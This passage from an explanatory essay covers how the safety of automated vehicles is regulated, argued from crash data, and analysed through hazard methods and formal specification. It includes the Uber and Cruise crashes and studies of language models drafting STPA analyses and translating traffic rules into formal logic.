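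Most of the evidence is weaker than a proof. Suppose the car brakes correctly in 500 track tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 500 successes in a row is about e^(−500p), which drops to 5% when *p* is 0.6%. The tests rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 0.6%, or one failure in 167 attempts. In general, when no test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests. This limit applies only if the tests resemble real driving conditions.

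The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may collect support for the claim and neglect the right-hand column. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. This is a good reason to have somebody outside the company review the case.

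### The UN regulation of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted a framework for automated driving that relies on safety cases. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that it consists of two parallel texts, because countries regulate vehicles under two different treaties:

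| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Typical users | The EU, Japan and South Korea, where regulators approve vehicles before sale | The United States, Canada and China, which are outside the 1958 Agreement |
| Legal force | Binding on the countries that apply it | None until a country writes it into its own law |

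The binding text is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the treaty's members on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted and take effect around 30 January 2027. Sandhu and colleagues expected the global text to enter into force about a month after formal notification, but manufacturers need not comply with it until their own governments act.

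The system must perform the whole driving task within its operating domain. This includes avoiding collisions, obeying traffic law, handing control safely to a human where the design allows for one, and falling back to a safe manoeuvre when it can't continue. Its overall level of safety must be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", but the framework doesn't set a fixed performance figure for this.

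Manufacturers need a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. UN News (2026) reports that it must cover the system's full life cycle and undergo audits. According to Sandhu and colleagues, the obligations extend to suppliers and software developers.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, lists simulation, track tests and driving on real roads as required validation. Manufacturers must also show that their simulators are credible. An amendment on GlobalAutoRegs, proposed two weeks before the vote, would have required them to document what each set of simulation tools covers and where its limits are. These limits matter because a simulator that doesn't model icy roads can't provide evidence about driving on ice, however many miles the car covers in it.

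Vehicles in service must carry a data recorder. Manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operating domain among the reportable events. The system must also allow remote shutdown. The framework assumes that a car's software does not keep learning while it drives. This makes sense, because a safety case based on last month's behaviour would be weak evidence for the safety of a car whose behaviour had since changed.

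The framework still requires a good deal of hazard analysis, but the manufacturer now does it and the regulator judges the result. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, describes the safety case as the central requirement, which the manufacturer must use to show that it has identified and mitigated the hazards. The amendment proposed in June also dealt with how manufacturers describe the system's responses to failures, such as switching to a backup or withdrawing the automated function. A company could not write such a description without first working out what can fail.

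The "careful driver" is less well defined. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the phrase as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they interpret it, and no approach would count as better than another. One company might compare its car with a mathematical model of an alert driver in simulated emergencies, and another with crash statistics. Countries under the 1958 Agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer might apply to whichever authority accepts the interpretation that suits it best.

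### How safe is safe enough?

The UK has tried harder than most countries to settle what the goal should be. In the consultation that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the two Law Commissions received 89 responses on their three proposed standards:

| Standard | In favour |
|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful human driver | 22 (25%) |
| As safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault | 5 (6%) |
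| Safer, overall, than the average human driver | 24 (27%) |
| A variation or some other approach | 38 (43%) |

Everyone agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested starting with an improvement of perhaps 5 to 10% and raising it over time. The Institute of Highway Engineers wanted at least 75% fewer casualties, because the industry had promised a large reduction. Transport for London considered all three standards too low, because the city aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries from its transport network by 2041.

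Average drivers are much less safe than careful ones, because the average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or disqualified. Some developers warned that a strict standard would delay the use of cars that could already save lives. Insurers replied that people would reject cars that had too many accidents. The Law Commissions concluded that the choice of standard depends on which risks the public will accept, so ministers should make it. They wanted ministers to publish a measurable standard that included a comparison with the harm caused by human drivers in Great Britain.

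The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, written with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and will make the roads safer overall. The draft statement in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) sets the standard at the minimum the Act allows, which is equivalence to careful and competent drivers. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, and the next step is the government's response. ITS UK, an industry body, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

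The draft has ten principles, including that vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards proactively, adapt to the weather, behave predictably, take particular care around vulnerable people and operate only within the limits of their design.

It has no numerical target. The Department for Transport argues that trials in Britain will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some time, that crash rates vary with the type of road and the quality of police records, and that crash figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. These are fair reasons, but without a target Britain lacks the benchmark that the Law Commissions considered essential, at least until monitoring produces one. Ministers must assess the fleet's performance every year.

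The draft describes behaviour instead of setting a number, which leaves developers with much of the work of specification. For example, it says vehicles should "maintain safe margins", but a developer must still decide whether that means 7 metres or 40. The draft also says that any human drivers used for comparison should be unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Applied strictly, this would exclude most of the motorists in the recordings that Maierhofer and colleagues checked. Ordinary crash statistics also don't show how many miles such drivers cover, so their crash rate is hard to calculate.

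### Arguing from crash rates

Once enough cars are on the road, a developer can use crash data to argue that they are safe. It divides the number of crashes of a given severity by the distance driven, then compares that rate with an estimate for human drivers on similar roads. This requires no agreement about following distances or the meaning of "endanger".

The best-known figures come from Waymo. The Department for Transport cites the company's peer-reviewed research on 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025. The research found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Waymo supplied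 the data for both studies, but small errors in the estimate for human drivers are unlikely to explain differences this large.

The choice of comparison still matters. The Law Commissions note that motorways are safer per mile than other roads, and that buses are much safer than cars, so a driverless bus should be compared with other buses. Some respondents wanted to compare automated vehicles with new cars that have the best driver assistance. The country matters too, since some American states have more than four times Britain's rate of road deaths. If a fleet had 85% fewer crashes than drivers in a place four times as dangerous as Britain, its crash rate would be only 40% below Britain's.

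Deaths are too rare to compare over this distance. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause less than one death over 56.7 million miles. By the same rule of thumb as for the track tests, a fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. If the fleet were only slightly safer than people, it would need billions of miles. Developers also update their software during that time, and the miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

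Crash rates can't justify a self-driving car's first deployment, because there is no crash data yet. HORIBA MIRA, an engineering company that responded to the Law Commissions, observed that nobody could compare the accident rates of railways and canals before the railways opened. Until that data exists, regulators have to rely on the safety case and on how the car handles a wide range of scenarios.

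### What an average can hide

A system can be safe on average and still behave dangerously in a particular situation. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over some distance, one of them beside a stopped school bus, while a robotaxi fleet would have 15 over the same distance, five of them beside stopped school buses. The fleet has 85% fewer crashes overall, but it is five times as dangerous to children getting off a bus. Waymo's recall of its software over school buses shows that this worry is realistic.

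Koopman and Widen therefore want more than a favourable total, and their criteria for acceptable safety include avoiding negligent driving, meeting fine-grained limits on risk, and dealing with fairness between groups. The Law Commissions add that a standard based on the average driver would allow an occasional crash of the kind that drunk drivers cause. People go to prison for such crashes, and society is unlikely to accept them from a machine as part of the expected total.

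People who defend crash rates as a measure of safety have two replies. One is that delay also kills people. If a fleet prevents most serious crashes, keeping it off the road until it has no bad scenarios would let people die whom it could have saved. This is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but it does little to justify leaving a known fault in place, since the company can usually keep its cars away from the dangerous situation while it repairs the software.

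The other reply is to break the average down by group, as Waymo does for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Those figures largely address the fear that automated cars protect their passengers at other people's expense. But each group has fewer crashes to count, and for children beside school buses there may be almost none on either side of the comparison. A developer can get more data by counting mistakes instead of injuries, such as passing a bus that is letting children off, but someone must first define exactly what counts as an illegal pass.

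## Can a hazard analysis find everything that matters?

If analysts miss a hazard, the behavioural model built from their analysis has no rule for it, and a model checker can confirm every rule while the hazard remains. Similarly, a developer can count how often vehicles illegally pass school buses only if somebody has thought of school buses.

Researchers cannot easily measure how often a hazard analysis misses hazards, because nobody has a complete list to compare it with. They can compare techniques with one another, or take an accident and work out whether an analysis would have found the scenario beforehand.

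### Twenty-one students and three techniques

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older techniques, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis. In fault tree analysis, engineers start from an accident and work back through the combinations of events that could cause it.

Twenty-one students at the University of Stuttgart worked in three randomly assigned teams of seven. Each team applied all three techniques, each to a different system: train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. For each technique, a team had two hours of training, then two hours to derive safety requirements for the software and agree on a single list. The experiment produced nine lists, three for each technique.

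| Average per list | Fault tree analysis | Failure modes and effects analysis | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements found | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of all types of requirement found | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The differences in the first row were statistically significant, even with so few lists. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA was the most effective technique but also the slowest. Calling it the slowest is slightly misleading, because STPA took 23% longer than failure modes and effects analysis but found about 36% more, so it also found more per minute.

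The first measure, called recall, can't show how much the students missed. It divides the number of requirements found with one technique by the total found with all three. The three shares add up to 100%, so the total seems to be the three counts added together. A hazard that all three teams missed isn't in that total. The measure also gives a trivial requirement the same weight as a vital one.

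The students had little experience of safety analysis and only two hours for work that can take professionals months. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also develop software for STPA, although they did not tell the students what they expected to find. The experiment is decent evidence that STPA helps beginners write a longer and more varied list, but it provides little evidence about experts.

The overlap between independent teams' lists would be more informative. Suppose one team finds 60 hazards, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards, so it has probably found about half of all hazards, which suggests a total of 100. Together the teams have found 80, so about 20 are still missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The true number of hazards is probably higher, because both teams will tend to miss the ones that are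 harder to think of.

Evidence from larger systems comes mostly from case studies. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe one from 2014, in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and compared the results with those of ARP 4761, the aviation industry's recommended process. STPA identified hazards that ARP 4761 omitted, particularly ones involving software, people and operations. STPA is designed to find such hazards, but the comparison is weaker evidence because Leveson invented the method and the wheel brakes were a worked example. A better test would be to have independent professionals analyse a real system before it enters service, then compare the hazards they list with what later goes wrong.

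### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no pedestrian crossing. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | The radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
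| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The classification changes to "bicycle", not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | It changes to "other", partly in the car's lane, and the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | It changes to "bicycle", fully in the car's path, and the software registers an emergency |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | An alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow the car gradually |
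| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. It also assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her speed if it had steadily classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did. The NTSB writes that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

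The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed this pause because it feared that false alarms could make the car brake violently. Uber expected the operator to step in, but the car gave no alert when the pause began. The software was also designed not to brake hard if braking could soften a collision but not prevent it. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking.

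Based on the speeds in the table, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the pause began. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, but immediate hard braking would probably have made the impact much slower or prevented it.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB gives her distraction as the probable cause and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Fortune (2019) reports that the Uber unit that tested the cars had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan, and that less than five months before the crash it had reduced the operators in each car from two to one.

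To prevent the crash, an analysis would have needed to include the hazardous scenario in which the car, travelling at 45 mph on a city road at night, keeps its speed and lane while a person crosses away from any crosswalk. STPA should lead an analyst to this scenario, because the analyst has to say when withholding the command "brake" would be dangerous. An obvious answer is when someone is crossing the car's path, whether or not there is a crosswalk.

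Engineers could still leave out the scenario if they list only "pedestrian at a crosswalk" in the operating domain. They are more likely to do this if they start from traffic law, because the woman was breaking it.

STPA would also have drawn attention to the deliberate one-second pause, which made the brake command come too late. A diagram of the control structure would have shown that the operator got no signal when the software held back the brakes. The discarded positions are harder to find, because an analyst would have to work out why the computer might not register a crossing pedestrian, with help from someone who knew how the tracking worked.

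After an accident, it is easy to find the scenario in a table. Even so, the Tempe accident is weak evidence against hazard analysis, because Uber seems to have done too little of it.

### San Francisco, 2023

The accident that ended Cruise's driverless service in San Francisco is a harder test of hazard analysis. On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan pulled away from a traffic light side by side. A woman crossing against the signal walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, the Cruise car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

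*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car wrongly classified the collision as an impact on its side. According to Exponent's report, as covered in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car also failed to detect where the woman was and was wrong about its own location. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The car never recognised that someone was underneath. It stopped because it detected a slipping wheel, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

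The dragging corresponds to a short hazardous scenario: the car has just hit something that may be a person, the person is under the car, and the car pulls over. If an analyst lists "pull over" as a command, STPA gives a table like this:

| Type of unsafe control action | "Pull over" after a collision |
|---|---|
| Not given | The car stays in a busy lane after a harmless bump |
| Given when it leads to a hazard | The car moves while a person is under it or against it |
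| Too early | The car moves before anyone has checked where the people nearby are |
| Stopped too soon | The car halts halfway and blocks two lanes |

The second row describes the accident. The analyst has to consider that a person could be under the car, but doesn't have to predict the collision with the Nissan. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision. People can end up under cars in many ways, and one requirement about pulling over would cover them all, even if the staff were right that nobody would predict this particular chain of events. Koopman suggests that the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath, is unambiguous.

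The first impact involves a different scenario, in which a vehicle in the next lane is about to hit a pedestrian, she may land in front of the car, and the car keeps its speed. STPA and HAZOP are less helpful here because they focus on the car's own commands and functions rather than on what other road users may do to each other. The Cruise car's software had the same gap. Almost five seconds before the car hit the woman, the software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility.

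A more general requirement could still have prevented the first impact. The woman entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and braking at that moment would have avoided contact. The car sent its braking command about half a second after she entered the lane.

Traffic law would also have helped in San Francisco. California requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and reduce speed, but the Cruise car sped up by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds that the woman was crossing its lane. A hazard analysis might not have produced this requirement. But engineers who relied on the law might have overlooked the pedestrian in Tempe, which is a good argument for using both sources.

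The pull-over was a safety measure, meant to get a car out of traffic after a problem. Stranded robotaxis had blocked streets in San Francisco, and Koopman suspects that the resulting criticism influenced the design. If so, a requirement that addressed one hazard created a worse one. He recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision. In this case the remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. Waiting can also be hazardous when requests back up, as they did at Waymo during the power cut, so engineers would have to analyse this remedy too.

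Neither commissioned report covers Cruise's safety engineering practices, so they do not settle whether its analysts missed the scenario or dismissed it.

### Looking for false assumptions

Engineers can search for some missing scenarios by denying their own assumptions. Innes, Ireland and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation*, illustrate this with a car whose doors must be locked when it is moving and unlocked when it is not. The lock controller relies on pulses from the wheels. To prove that it meets the requirement, the engineers need three assumptions:

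1. The wheels send pulses exactly when they are turning.
2. The doors lock exactly when the controller signals them to.
3. The wheels turn exactly when the car is moving.

Each assumption, if false, gives a different way for the doors to be unlocked while the car is moving. The first two involve a failed signal. In the third, everything works but the car is sliding with its wheels stopped, much like the airliner whose wheels skimmed across a wet runway. Innes and colleagues then use a driving simulator to search for conditions that make the assumption false.

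Applied to Uber's car, the method could have started with the assumption that pedestrians cross at crosswalks and immediately produced the Tempe scenario. But somebody would have had to write that assumption down first, and often nobody notices making the assumptions that cause trouble. The method is also only a proof of concept.

### Too many requirements

Analysts who try to find every hazard can produce more requirements than anyone can use. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues, 2025) reports that STPA identifies up to a few thousand requirements for a helicopter operation or for autonomous vehicles and the organisations around them. Many are duplicates, and it is easy to overlook an important one.

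The air taxi study by Elizebeth and colleagues was smaller, with 432 requirements. El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, explain how the team ranked the unsafe control actions behind them, using three scores:

- **Severity** runs from 1 to 20. An action that could kill everyone involved scores 20, and one that could cause only minor injuries scores 10. Losing all customer satisfaction scores 16.
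- **Controller impact** runs from 1 to 6, depending on how high the controller is in the control structure. The regulator scores 6 and the pilot scores 1.
- **Expert judgement** combines ratings of how disruptive and critical the action is, how hard it is to detect, how many organisations it affects, and whether existing regulations already deal with it.

The team multiplied severity by controller impact and plotted the result against the expert score on a five-by-five grid to pick out the 110 high-priority actions.

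The multiplication has some odd results. A pilot who requests a landing too late, while descending towards a busy aerodrome in poor visibility, could cause deaths, but the request scores only 20 × 1 = 20. A regulator who issues a certificate too late, keeping an aircraft that is ready to fly waiting, scores 12 × 6 = 72. Experts rated the late landing request as much more urgent than the late certificate. El Badaoui and colleagues accept that using one impact score for everything a controller does may be inaccurate.

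Experts also disagree with each other. One ranked an aerodrome's failure to divert aircraft when its holding area was full above a mistake in the weight and balance calculations before take-off, while another ranked these two unsafe actions the other way round. To reduce subjectivity, the team varied every expert rating at random by up to 10%, repeated this 1,000 times, and used the average rank plus a penalty for instability. The simulation shows which ranks depend on tiny differences in the ratings. But it will not correct an expert's mistake in rating a serious danger as low, because every variation stays within 10% of that rating.

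Chen and colleagues scored the requirements themselves on four factors:

| Factor | Weight | What scores highest |
|---|---|---|
| Type of remedy | 40% | A design that eliminates the cause, with training and signs at the bottom |
| Regulatory gap | 30% | A requirement that no existing regulation covers |
| Time | 15% | A quick remedy |
| Cost | 15% | A cheap remedy |

They combined this score with the priority of the unsafe action that each requirement addresses, then merged duplicates, which reduced the 432 requirements to 202. It is sensible to start with quick and cheap remedies, but slowness or expense would be a poor reason to leave a remedy out.

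Ranking can also lead engineers to neglect hazards that a thorough analysis was meant to catch. Almost two-thirds of the unsafe actions fell below the cut and had no causal analysis at that stage. Because the expert score depends partly on whether an action seems likely, engineers who regard a person under the car as an absurd hypothetical could identify that scenario, rank it near the bottom and never return to it.

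### Analyses drafted by language models

Language models make long lists of unsafe control actions easy to produce. Tetteh and colleagues had models from five companies apply STPA to an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and the landing controller of an uncrewed aircraft. Claude Sonnet 4 listed about four times as many unsafe control actions per system as GPT-4o. Repeating the analyses with different random seeds usually changed a model's count by much less, so the choice of model affected the count more than chance did. Both models are now well behind the best available.

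Nobody compared these lists with an expert's, so the longer ones may contain more real hazards or just more text. A third model's answer broke off in eight places, where the tool recorded "not applicable" and marked it as a fallback. A reader who missed the mark would think the model had found no hazard.

Models can also cite standards that don't exist, or write constraints too vague to test. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 21 instructions to prevent such mistakes and tried them on 20 requests designed to provoke unsafe answers. The average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05. Specific instructions evidently help, though the researchers judged safety by their own rubric.

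They also propose applying STPA to the analysis tool itself. The controllers would include the language model, the program that checks its output and the engineer in charge. Unsafe control actions include issuing a report with unresolved errors, or letting a tampered system description influence the analysis. The researchers used these to derive eight rules for the tool, such as logging every call to the model.

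To test whether the rules follow from the tool's design, the researchers had language models analyse a description of the tool and searched the analyses for keywords matching each rule. A strong pair of models covered all eight rules and a weaker pair covered three. The researchers conclude that the models' capability limits coverage, but their other results make this doubtful. The weaker pair covered six rules when it had no special instructions, and all eight when it had a longer description of the tool. The researchers also acknowledge that a longer analysis is more likely to contain the keywords.

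The proposal is still useful, because an unrecorded change of model or a missing log could undermine a safety case. But a tool used to analyse itself may miss the same kinds of problem that it misses in other systems.

A language model could easily supply a second list for the overlap estimate described above. But two models trained on much the same text would probably miss many of the same hazards, and the large overlap would make their lists look more complete than they are.

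### Repeating the analysis

Defenders of hazard analysis can reply that it does not have to find everything on the first attempt. Tetteh and colleagues require their tool to state that its analysis is a starting point and "not exhaustive". Hawkins and colleagues repeat the analysis as the design becomes more detailed. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 assume from the start that some hazardous scenarios are unknown. When operation reveals a new one, the analysts add it and revise the requirements.

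Both companies revised their systems. After Tempe, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. It also restored the second operator and made Volvo's emergency braking available. According to Fortune, Uber told investigators that the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles.

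The reply is fair, since no other source of requirements is complete either. But in both cases the revision came after someone was badly hurt or killed. Repeating the analysis protects people only if developers also learn from near misses and report them honestly. Cruise acknowledges that California suspended its driverless permits partly on the grounds that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the next morning.

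A log of surprises can also help a developer judge how much is still missing. Suppose a fleet has recorded 200 surprises, and 10 of them are of a kind that has occurred only once. The chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is then roughly 10 in 200, or 5%. If the fleet moves to another city or starts driving in snow, the developer can no longer rely on that figure. The estimate also doesn't measure how severe the next new kind will be, so even when the figure is low, a rare collision could still lead to an accident like Cruise's.

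## Does the formal version keep the meaning of the original rule?

A proof that a car obeys a formula is useful only if the formula means what people had in mind. Engineers can choose the right hazard or law and still write a sensible-looking formula that means something slightly different. This mistake is hard to catch because the car can obey the formula perfectly.

### Two readings of "endangered"

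Rizaldi and colleagues take "endangered" in the German overtaking rule to mean that the driver behind could not stop in time if the overtaking car made an emergency stop.

Another reasonable reading is that a manoeuvre endangers the driver behind if it forces them to brake abruptly. On this reading, the driver behind must never need to brake harder than 2 m/s² as long as the overtaking car keeps its speed. Maierhofer and colleagues use the same figure as their threshold for abrupt braking. Both readings are compatible with the court decisions that Rizaldi and colleagues consulted.

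Suppose that drivers take one second to react and that both cars can brake at 8 m/s²:

| Situation | Actual gap | Emergency-stop reading | Gentle-braking reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cars are travelling at 20 m/s in dense traffic | 12 m | Needs 20 m, so the driver behind is endangered | Needs no particular gap, so nobody is endangered |
| A car pulls out of a slow queue at 10 m/s, and the car behind is approaching at 30 m/s | 100 m | Needs 80 m, so nobody is endangered | Needs 120 m, so the driver behind is endangered |

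In the second situation, if the car in front makes an emergency stop, the driver behind covers 30 metres while reacting and then needs 50 metres more than the car in front to stop. If the car in front keeps its speed instead, the driver behind closes the gap by 20 metres while reacting and by another 100 while braking gently.

Each reading is stricter in one of the two situations, so engineers can't just choose the stricter one. They could require the car to satisfy both, but it might then wait a long time for a gap in heavy traffic.

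The engineers have to choose an interpretation first, but they have no authority to decide what the law means. Courts have that authority, but they usually rule after a crash and only on the case before them. Regulators can decide in advance. For example, UN Regulation No. 79, on steering equipment, sets a numerical test for assisted lane changes. The vehicle behind must be able to stay at least one second's travel behind the car changing lanes without braking harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds into the manoeuvre. The required gap is 20 metres in the first situation and about 85 in the second, so the test gives the same results as the emergency-stop reading. But the test covers driver assistance, and a court interpreting the traffic code need not adopt it.

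Courts can add a great deal to a rule. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) lists twenty rules that German courts derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. For example, a driver may not cross the line to identify someone who has committed a harmless offence. Properly stowed cargo may stick out over the line if this avoids endangering traffic on the right and does not endanger oncoming traffic. An engineer who read only the definition of the marking would probably not infer either rule.

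### A short sentence and a long formula

Even when everyone agrees on the meaning, the formula can be hard to write. Sogokon and colleagues repeat a well-known example by Matthew Dwyer and colleagues. Between a call from a floor and the doors opening there, a lift may arrive at that floor at most twice. If "here" means that the lift is at that floor, and ∨ stands for "or", the rule in temporal logic is

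□((call ∧ ◇open) → ((¬here ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨ ((here ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨ ((¬here ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨ ((here ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨ (¬here U open))))))))))

The five "untils" correspond to five stages in the lift's journey: away, at the floor, away, at the floor, away. The doors may open at the end of any stage.

The formula has consequences that few readers of the sentence would expect. Because of the condition ◇open, it applies only if the doors eventually open, so a lift that passes the floor a hundred times without ever opening its doors complies. If the lift is already at the floor when someone calls it, the formula counts that as the first of the two arrivals, though a tenant could fairly object that the lift was already there and so did not arrive.

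Sometimes the chosen logic can't express the rule at all. The temporal logic used so far describes one run at a time, so it can't express the rule that a robot must always be able to reach a certain room, whatever it does. That requires a logic that covers the alternatives open to the robot at each moment. A single run also doesn't show whether the robot took the shortest route, because that depends on the other runs it could have taken.

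### Patterns and restricted English

Dwyer and colleagues responded to this difficulty with a catalogue of specification patterns. An engineer chooses a kind of statement, such as "this never happens" or "this leads to that", and a period when it applies, such as "always" or "between two events". The catalogue supplies a formula to fill in. The lift rule, for instance, combines "this happens at most twice" with "between two events". Sogokon and colleagues also describe a catalogue for robot missions, which includes a patrol where the robot visits every location equally often.

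With a catalogue, the engineer still has to find the right entry and read its formula. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) avoids this by giving a restricted form of English an exact meaning. The user writes a sentence with fixed slots, and the tool generates the formula. For the following car, the sentence could be:

*When gap_short the car shall within 0.5 seconds satisfy braking.*

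The slots here are a condition, a component, a time limit and a response. The user can add the mode in which the rule applies, such as motorway driving. If the user leaves out the time limit, FRET defaults to "eventually", so the car could brake ten minutes later and still comply with the rule.

The formal meaning may also be weaker than the user expects. "Within 0.5 seconds" only requires the car to be braking at some moment in that half second, so a brief touch of the brakes is enough. To keep the car braking until the gap is safe, the user needs to add another sentence with "until". Somebody also has to define terms such as "gap_short", as with the templates that Hawkins and colleagues recommend.

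### How well language models translate

Lawmakers don't write in restricted English, so a person or a program has to translate their rules into a formal version. Early translation programs either accepted only restricted sentences or matched sentences to patterns. Language models are now the most common way to translate rules into temporal logic, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026).

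Zin and colleagues had GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, translate their twenty white-line rules into Prolog, a programming language in which programs consist of logical rules. A single prompt leads the model through four stages:

1. Identify who does what, under which conditions, and whether the rule requires, forbids or permits it. Add any facts that the rule takes for granted, such as that the line separates opposing traffic.
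2. Describe the road scene in plain words.
3. Turn the description into logic, reusing terms from a list of 60 where possible.
4. Present the rule, the scene, the code and a short explanation in a fixed format.

A translation counted as correct if the code ran and a human assessor judged it faithful to the rule. Of the 20 rules, 15 were translated correctly with the four-stage prompt and 12 with a simpler prompt containing 19 worked examples. The same kind of simpler prompt produced 11 correct translations when the rules were in a semi-restricted English. The four-stage prompt fixed four of the simpler prompt's mistakes and introduced one, but this difference is too small to rule out chance.

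The assessors' standard also left out the hardest part, which is making vague phrases specific. The model often turned such a phrase into a term like "safe_distance" without specifying any distance. Zin and colleagues regard this as faithful to the law. In Rizaldi and colleagues' terms, the model codified the rules but did not concretise them. Prolog also has no built-in operators for time, so "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent ban.

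*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent safety, reports a much lower figure for one benchmark, where 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into the planning language PDDL were semantically correct. In PDDL, a user describes some objects, their starting state and a goal, and a program called a planner searches for a series of actions that reaches the goal.

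The benchmark in *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) consists of puzzles about stacking blocks, moving balls and painting floor tiles. The lower figure is for GPT-4o without any examples, and the higher one is for the best model with extra training on the task. A program judges each translation by converting it and a reference answer into graphs of objects and facts, filling in anything the goal implies, and checking whether the graphs match. One block in the wrong starting position therefore makes the whole translation wrong.

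Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were grammatical and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve. But about 70% of all the translations were solvable and described a different problem from the one in the text. In those cases, a planner would find a valid plan for the wrong task, and a verifier could confirm that the plan reached the wrong goal. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance.

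GPT-4o is two and a half years old, so these figures are a poor guide to current models. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals and found that 92% to 96% of the answers were correct. The task was easier because the models were given the objects and rules of each domain and had to translate only the goal. Half of the goals were impossible to express with the terms supplied, and a model got credit for saying so, whatever reason it gave, so a program that rejected every goal would have scored 50%.

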